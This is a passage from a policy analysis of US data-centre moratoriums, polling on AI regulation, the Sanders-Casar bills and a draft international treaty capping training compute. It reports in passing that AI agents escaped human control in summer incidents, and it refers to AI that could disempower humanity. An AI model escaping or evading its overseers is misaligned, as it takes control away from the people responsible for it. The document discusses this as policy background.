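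The 23-point gap is good evidence that people accept supervision more readily than a halt. DHM Research paid for the poll itself, which removes one source of bias. Still, the ban question demanded more of respondents, because a construction ban has obvious downsides, while few people can easily picture those of a safety test. Respondents also did not have to accept higher prices or slower progress in return for testing. The safety-test question left "most powerful" undefined, so the 89% can't be read as support for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

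### Opposition to a data centre nearby

Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports that the share of voters in Heatmap's polls who would oppose one nearby rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May. By mid-August it had reached 75% in a sample of 2,045 registered voters.

Other pollsters have found less opposition, again partly because of the options they offered. Gallup found 71% opposed in March 2026, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). At about the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found 49% of 1,330 adults opposed, 30% neutral and 21% supportive. An Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June, published by Reuters (2026), found 57% opposed to a centre in their community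 and 14% content to have one. The size of the majority is uncertain, but support is consistently low.

Virginia is an especially useful case because it has more experience of data centres than almost anywhere else. In 2023, 69% of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, but by spring 2026 only 35% said so, according to Halper, Clement and colleagues in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against*. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked the same question both times, so wording can't explain the fall. The 2026 figure is close to the 33% who said in a 2023 national poll that they would be comfortable with a nuclear power plant in their community.

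Some of this is the ordinary reluctance to live beside any large industrial site, which people can feel while wanting the site built elsewhere. But that doesn't seem to explain all of it. More than three-quarters of Marylanders opposed new data centres both in their communities and in the state (Wood, 2026, *Most Maryland residents don't want new data centers, UMBC poll finds*). In the Reuters poll, 64% of Americans disagreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing.

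CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know a lot about data centres. Better information could change some minds, though Virginia's experience suggests that familiarity doesn't necessarily help the industry.

### Bills, water and distrust of AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports the share of adults who thought each of five possible effects of data centres was mostly bad. Pew surveyed 10,548 adults in July and August 2026, repeating questions from January.

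| Effect on | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

In the Reuters poll, 77% of respondents feared that AI would raise electricity prices, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Residents also object to noise, the loss of farmland and the strain on water supplies. WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* describes anger in Wisconsin at local officials who were not open about their talks with developers. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) raises fairness as another concern, tracing much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from xAI's site there.

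Tax breaks for data centres have also become unpopular. Virginians' support for giving them to data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, and 73% of Oregon voters opposed using them to attract data centres. Yet 56% of Virginians still thought data centres were good for job growth, so many people evidently accept part of the industry's economic case but still oppose data centres.

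It is less clear how much of the opposition concerns AI itself. Levy thought the local worries rested on whether people expected AI to benefit or threaten them. Public opinion of AI is generally poor. In Oregon, about 60% of voters had negative feelings about AI and chatbots, and 71% about the data centres that power AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, while 17% expected it to help.

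None of these figures separates fear of dangerous models from worries about jobs, schools or false information. The governors' stated reasons are also almost entirely local. Hochul spoke of utility bills, water and noise when she signed her order, and Abbott's audit covers power, water, subsidies, ownership and effects on neighbours, but not what a centre's owner will train.

The best available test of why people support moratoriums is whether their support weakens when companies offer to fix the local problems. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Such commitments would give people who wanted a moratorium mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe little reason to change their minds.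 The result therefore suggests that at least some supporters see a moratorium as a way to get better terms. However, a majority may still support moratoriums after such commitments, and the poll tested hypothetical promises that companies would have to spend money to keep.

### Economic and property-rights objections

Opponents argue that moratoriums drive away investment. An Amazon executive said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars because of Kotek's permit freeze. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, called New York's twelve-month pause "far too long", and the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said it killed well-paid union jobs, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). President Trump wrote that communities would refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

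Some good evidence supports the tax argument. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centres, has cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade. Only 25% of its voters thought data centres had improved property tax rates, so either they don't know about the cut or they don't credit it to the industry. Critics reply that a finished centre employs few people and that states often give up much of the revenue. Oregon's incentives for data centres total more than $400 million a year.

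A pause may also be an unnecessarily blunt way to protect households from higher bills. Utilities can require a data centre's owner to pay for grid upgrades and commit to buying power for many years. According to Rystad Energy, Virginia will from January require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. The firm expects such rules to have more lasting effects than the moratoriums. Supporters of a pause can answer that these rules take time to write and a project approved in the meantime may escape them. This is a good argument for a short pause with a firm end date, but it only weakly supports a ten-year ban.

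The property-rights objection is that an owner who bought land for a data centre, perhaps after officials encouraged the project, loses the use of it without compensation. According to National Law Review, state law often protects "vested rights", meaning approvals an owner already holds. Mondaq's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals For Statewide Audit, Stops Short Of Ban* (2026) adds that the restrictions leave companies free to enforce existing rights or go to court. Developers without approval have a weaker objection, since zoning has always allowed communities to refuse projects. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, raised a related concern about ending tax breaks, asking what legal exposure the state would face if it broke contracts.

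Critics also question the size limits. Limits of 20 to 25 megawatts may have no clear technical basis and can fall below the level at which utilities treat a customer as unusually large. But they exempt ordinary data centres and cover the huge sites that worry people most.

Moratoriums can have unintended effects. National Law Review notes that existing data centres may raise rents because they face less new competition, which would favour companies that already have computing power over those that don't. *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that Oregon's transport department held up 20 permit applications for fibre broadband because of Governor Kotek's order on state land.

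Disputes over data centre bans are mostly complaints by or about businesses. A limit on new buildings raises fewer privacy concerns than a know-your-customer rule because it doesn't stop anyone from using a computer or require anyone to disclose what they do with one. Supporters of "right to compute" laws nevertheless treat limits on computing as a matter of civil liberties.

### Vetoes and executive orders

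Elected officials have been more divided than poll respondents. In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium, which would have blocked data centres above 20 megawatts until autumn 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it.

Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a bill to regulate large data centres even though it had support from both parties. Scott said existing rules already protected electricity customers and the landscape, and the bill would make Vermont look hostile to new businesses. The bill was milder than the ban that 64% of Vermonters supported, so his veto fairly clearly went against public opinion. But no large project was planned, so voters had little immediate reason to punish him.

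Hochul and Abbott, by contrast, acted in the months before they faced re-election. Hochul's order was milder than the legislature's bill. Bill Conrad, a Democratic assemblyman who had voted for the bill, suggested that she was partly trying to appease people, which is plausible given the timing. Kotek was also running in Oregon, where she and her Republican opponent had clashed over data centres.

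### The November 2026 elections

In Monterey Park, California, 86.3% of voters supported a ban on data centres. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the 41 measures. Many of the others were much weaker, including nine non-binding questions. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

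About 77% of those voting opposed data centre development, according to Capital B, close to Heatmap's 75% in August. Opposition evidently holds up in a real campaign. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to the group Data Center Resistance. However, the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, which usually happens where a project has already made people angry. More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where a statewide poll published in October found smaller majorities. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on megawatts.

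Candidates who promised pauses also did well. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) lists new governors in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico who had campaigned for a pause. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed one, which together have 41% of planned American capacity. Investors were alarmed, and the S&P 500 share index fell more than 4% two days after the vote.

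These results don't show that data centres decided the races. Democrats gained more than 260 state legislative seats across the country, so many of their candidates would probably have won whatever they said about construction. Texas is an especially poor test because Abbott had imposed a pause himself and lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a stricter one. The candidates contrasted more sharply in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him by about five points. Trump had carried the state three times. But Husted had introduced a bill to make data centres pay for the extra electricity and water they need, and the national swing may have been enough to defeat him.

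Many voters consider AI and data centres important, but few name data centres as their top concern. Capital B cites a survey in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. In Marquette's August poll, only 5% named data centres as their top concern, placing the issue seventh, while 43% named inflation and the economy. These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Data centres are also partly a cost-of-living issue, as The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) points out, so some voters who chose inflation may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

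Even on the lower figure, data centres appear to matter to more voters than reporting thresholds do. Pew found that 58% of Americans disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes or communities, whereas nearly half of Californians told AIPI that a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Politicians can therefore see much more electoral risk in approving a data centre than in opposing a compute threshold.

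The new governors may do less than they promised. Texas resumed environmental permitting on November 17, two weeks after Abbott's defeat. Hinojosa has pledged a new moratorium from January 19 until the legislature passes protections, but Republicans still control the state Senate. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton wants a halt only until projects meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs, and Republicans still control both chambers.

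Most of the governors and new members of Congress elected in November did not support a ban or moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 35% of the governors elected supported one, while 59% preferred regulation or conditions on development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium, but only 16% of newly elected members of Congress supported a ban or pause at any level of government (23% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans).

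## Bills in Congress to halt data centres and pause advanced AI

Two bills before Congress would go further than any state moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced both in 2026. The first, written with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide. The second, written with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would stop companies from training advanced AI models until a new government department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban "superintelligence".

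### What the data centre bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would impose a moratorium on AI data centres from the day it became law. A site counts as an AI data centre if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, regardless of its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the capacity to supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, roughly what 14 H100 chips need.

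Under the second test, a company could not avoid the moratorium by denying that its new building was for AI. The test would also stop a university from building a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, because the bill lacks the exemptions that New York's order gives to research and hospitals.

Unlike most state and local moratoriums, the bill would also affect projects that already had permits. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished centres. The bill offers them no compensation, which makes the property-rights objection stronger than it is against most local bans. Owners couldn't upgrade existing centres either, which might rule out replacing old chips with faster ones.

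Existing centres could keep running, however, and the bill places no limit on what they train.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, including through policies to prevent job losses and spread AI companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

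One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress could still lift it without meeting any of the conditions, because it can always repeal its own laws. The bill's more important effect would be to make companies stop building until Congress agreed on AI rules, whereas they can now keep building during a deadlock.

The bill also requires reporting, but of a very different kind from Biden's. The Energy Department would publish quarterly figures on each centre's water and electricity use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. Residents would learn a lot from these figures about a centre's effect on their area. Computing power and training runs aren't on the list of required contents, so regulators would learn almost nothing about the AI a centre produced.

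Finally, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI elsewhere, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to be comparable on the whole list of conditions, including the protections for workers and communities. Few countries, if any, would qualify. Even the EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so the ban would probably cover most American allies as well as China.

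The sponsors want to slow AI itself, whereas the governors who paused construction gave almost entirely local reasons. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as giving "democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez listed surveillance by immigration officers, sexually explicit deepfakes and higher electricity bills as harms that Congress had failed to prevent.

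### A pause defined by compute

The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would limit training directly. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it three weeks later. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

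Until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or release one that was not already on the market. The pause would therefore be a training cap while it lasted.

The cap would be low by current standards, at about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A 20-megawatt data centre could complete a run of that size in about 20 days. The EU uses the same figure only as a threshold for extra duties, whereas an American developer that crossed it during the pause would break the law.

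After the pause, licensing would replace the cap. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before each release, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on who ran the department. A president who disliked the bill could quickly approve weak rules, while one who wanted a longer halt could take years to fill the posts.

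The permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

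The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters because the earlier wording might have covered models that companies were already selling. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

The new wording didn't satisfy the industry. Caleb Max, who leads a trade group that wants business-friendly AI laws, said some executives could already claim to have passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish report on the bill, also describes a list of warning signs that a system is approaching superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. An adviser who helped draft the bill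 said the aim was to stop AI systems from repeatedly improving themselves. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, praised the test based on overpowering the government because it targets the danger without specifying how such a system would work.

Max and ControlAI focus on different consequences of defining advanced AI by its abilities rather than by compute. Such a definition is harder to evade, since a developer can't escape it by training more efficiently. But a developer can't know before training whether the finished model will surpass people in most domains, and that uncertainty is much more serious when the penalty is prison.

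### Prison terms and who could face them

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a company could lose the assets and intellectual property involved, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. By contrast, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

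Max called the penalties poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. The recklessness requirement partly answers this, because it should protect a developer who took reasonable care but misjudged a model. It doesn't help a developer who knows the facts but can't tell whether the definition covers them.

Ordinary chatbot users have little to fear from the bill, and nobody could train a model with 10^25 FLOP at home. But according to The Standard, the pause in the House bill would cover any change, however small, to a system above the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model for a few hours could therefore be breaking the law, even though the original developer had done nearly all the computation. Read literally, the rule would also prevent a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

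An exemption for minor or safety-related changes, similar to the EU's for light fine-tuning, would solve both problems without weakening the pause much.

The sponsors present themselves as the defenders of civil liberties. The data centre moratorium could not end until federal review protected privacy and civil rights. The bill's findings also quote Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, predicting that citizens would be on their "best behavior" because AI would constantly record them.

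### Why voters can support a ban and still prefer safety standards

Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, reported the most favourable poll result for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In September, 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters it surveyed supported the proposal and 25% did not, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The firm published the poll two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so respondents weren't judging a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The proposal in the poll also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Someone who strongly wanted one may have accepted both, so the 68% doesn't show how many people wanted either alone.

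AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had already found much lower support for a similar idea. The June survey asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. The standards option required companies to take safety and security measures, including measures to stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control. Under the option with no regulation, users alone would be responsible for any illegal activity.

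| Poll, 2026 | Restriction | Alternative | Chose restriction | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| AIPI, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AIPI, June | No local data centre | Data centre with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |
| AIPI, June | No local data centre | Data centre with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
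| Data for Progress, September | Pause and superintelligence ban | Not supporting the proposal | 68% | 25% |

A ban gets 21% support against standards and 63% against no regulation. Most voters could be ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so the gap need not mean that they don't know what they want. Standards also beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, which is consistent with that ranking.

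Since 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but only 21% chose it over standards, at least 42% of voters chose the ban in the first case but not in the second. They probably accepted a ban because it was the only protection on offer. AIPI likewise describes the 63% result as opposition to having no regulation more than support for a ban.

This also explains most of the gap between AIPI's 21% and Data for Progress's 68%. When a pollster asks about a single bill, the obvious alternative is for Congress to do nothing, so the 68% is best compared with AIPI's 63%. The sponsors' proposal would also lead to federal safety rules, so a voter whose first choice was mandatory standards could support it as a way to get them.

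It would be unfair for either side of the debate to quote only one of AIPI's results. The 63% doesn't show that most Americans want to stop AI development, and the 21% doesn't show that they would object to a pause if Congress failed to agree on anything else. The wording favoured the standards option, which was presented as a way to prevent frightening risks, with no mention of drawbacks, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point lead.

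Support for banning a local data centre fell by 19 points when the alternative was a centre with safeguards on its AI, such as safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers. These safeguards wouldn't reduce noise or electricity bills, so the fall suggests that some opposition to data centres is about AI, although some people may have found the regulated centre more responsible in general. The 38% who still wanted a ban probably had local objections that rules on AI couldn't address, or distrusted the rules.

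AIPI is less careful in its summary of the data centre results. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with safeguards. Those shares appear to come from a question in which the only other option was a centre without safeguards. When respondents could also choose no centre, only 47% chose the one with safeguards.

In the same survey, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The question's format encourages agreement. The result can't count as support for the sponsors' ban on superintelligence, because their ban is permanent and the statement opposes building such AI only until companies can show control. The statement is also compatible with mandatory standards, since a voter could reasonably think that a company would show control by passing a government safety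 test.

Other polls in September asked about the speed of development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% of respondents to a Politico survey favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered more choices, 30% wanted to pause, 47% to slow down, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to go faster.

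The Quinnipiac result is strong evidence that Americans want slower progress, since 77% chose one of the two cautious answers. But more people chose the milder answer, "slow down", than a pause. That answer is too vague to guide a legislator. It could mean mandatory tests, fewer data centres, or a training cap that rises every year.

### The argument about China

The most common objection to both bills is that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones waited. If the United States lost its lead, China could gain a military and economic advantage, and American rules would have no influence over the most capable models. Opponents add that premature rules would sacrifice benefits AI already brings, such as faster drug discovery, easier access to legal and medical expertise, and help for small businesses.

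Sanders replies that China and the United States share an interest in avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he compares avoiding them to nuclear arms control, noting that President Ronald Reagan, though an "arch-conservative", negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent other countries from developing it.

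The comparison is a better argument for an agreement than for the pause. Reagan and Gorbachev reduced their weapons together, whereas the bill would stop American training before seeking agreements with other countries. The findings in the data centre bill have the same weakness, because they quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both men made their support conditional on other countries doing the same.

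Supporters could still argue that a model nobody can control is dangerous to Americans whoever builds it, so winning the race would not make them safe. They could also argue that an American pause would make an offer to China more credible. Both are reasonable arguments for a short pause during negotiations, but they become weaker the longer a pause lasts without a Chinese response.

The data centre bill would ban exports of computing hardware to other countries, which its sponsors say would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI that "destroys the planet". The ban could slow countries that depend on American chips, but it wouldn't affect chips that a rival already owns or makes. It could also encourage allies to buy from another supplier.

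Polls suggest that voters don't see the race with China as a persuasive reason on its own to build AI quickly. When AIPI asked about the race in a June 2024 poll shared with TIME, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving quickly to build the most powerful AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024).

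The careful approach, however, meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, so a voter worried about China also had good reason to pick it. Caution had a smaller lead in AIPI's poll the following month, which set the two goals directly against each other. Keeping Americans safe from AI led staying ahead of China by 15 points.

Voters also seem more supportive of keeping AI technology from rivals than of coordinating internationally. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries. Overall, 55% of voters supported international coordination, one of the smaller majorities in the survey, and 26% opposed it.

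None of these questions covered whether people would support an American pause if China refused to join. The sponsors would most need to know this, because their bill doesn't make the pause depend on China.

### Support and opposition in Congress

Neither bill has received a vote. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported on the day the first bill was introduced that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Some Democrats publicly rejected it, with reactions including "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The bill would also stop construction in districts that want data centres, which gives their members a local reason to oppose it even if they worry about AI.

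The second bill was also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It conflicts with the policy of President Trump, whose June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Their support makes the bill harder to dismiss as uninformed, though their views may not be typical of their colleagues.

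Sanders and Casar also cite the companies' own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. After the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, the sponsors argued that the law should hold the companies to those promises. This is a good answer to the claim that a pause is extreme. But the companies promised to judge the danger for themselves, model by model, whereas the bill would stop every developer above the threshold.

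Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed with the sponsors that Congress should act quickly to prevent irreversible harm. But he said their bill overlooked other ways to prevent it, such as independent organisations that would check companies' safety practices.

Members of both parties have proposed milder laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the department could request a model's code, training data and weights, and that Congress would have to approve any change to the definition of a covered model. The threshold is ten times the one in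 the Sanders-Casar bill, and developers could legally exceed it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the even weaker Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Regulation therefore has some support in both parties, but the sponsors of the data centre moratorium and the pause on training are all on the left.

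Likely Democratic candidates for president in 2028 have mostly kept their distance from a ban. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible candidates rushed to publish their own AI plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Governor Newsom had just ordered California to speed up its work on independent oversight. AIPI's results suggest a good electoral reason to avoid a ban, since most voters' first choice is mandatory standards.

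Other Democrats have moved closer to Sanders. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, called for the party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

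The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, because bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins. Democratic control should make it easier to get a hearing. Trump could still veto anything that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, far more support than either bill has had so far.

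## Proposals for an international cap on training runs

The Sanders-Casar bill would stop American companies from training advanced models whether or not other countries followed. Some researchers think a pause has to cover every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty for such a pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

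All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be extremely dangerous. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. They accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. The draft is still useful for judging poll questions that mention a "global ban" in a single sentence, because it describes what enforcing one might involve.

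### What the draft agreement would prohibit

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members later. Either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that would oversee training, chips and research in every member country.

The rules for a new model would depend on the size of its training run. The table uses Heim and Koessler's prices and assumes that H100 chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

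| Size of run | Approximate chip cost | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Under $7,000 | Under 18 days | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | $7,000 to $700,000 | 18 days to 5 years | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Over $700,000 | Over 5 years | Prohibited |

The developer's government would have to report a run in the middle band beforehand and give the technical body access to all the code and training data. Training could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

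A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent anyone from improving those models much.

People could keep using today's AI services, so the agreement would mainly deprive them of future improvements. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as training models for medicine or self-driving cars, even above the 10^24 limit.

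### Who would be caught

The ban would be far stricter than any threshold in American or European law. Its limit is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold and a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Even GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as the draft would allow. Every leading AI company would therefore have to stop training new general-purpose models at anything near its usual scale.

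An individual with one data-centre chip could hardly break the ban. At the speed assumed in the table, about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a single H100 would need:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 80 years

Sixteen chips would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, and reach 50% of their peak. An owner willing to wait that long could, on those assumptions, complete an illegal run on a cluster too small to require registration. Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a company in a hurry but less so for someone determined to break the rules.

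The strong home computer described earlier would need about three years to reach even the monitoring threshold. Hobbyists would be safe at first.

The ban would affect only a few very rich companies, which is the usual defence of compute thresholds, but the monitoring that comes with it would also affect university laboratories and start-ups. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, and the European Commission's example of a small language model, with 3.8 billion parameters, uses seven times that much compute. A German university that wanted to train such a model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

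### Registering chips and restricting research

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips commonly come in servers of eight, so a third server in the same building would take an owner over this threshold. Biden's order required reports only from clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more.

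Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Large data centres could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring.

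Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and perhaps devices on the chips themselves. Owners would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors couldn't verify. A government that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection". If both members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Either member could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and each would continue to rely on spies and satellites to watch the other.

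Limits on machines wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with less compute. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient chips, and training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, with penalties strong enough to deter it. To check compliance, officials could interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

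As a last resort, member countries could use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a dangerous project, including one in a country that had never joined. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large clusters or make them unusable.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In one sequence they describe, the United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then tell each other about their large training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. This order fits American opinion reasonably well, since polls usually find more support for supervising AI than for halting it.

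### Other designs for a cap

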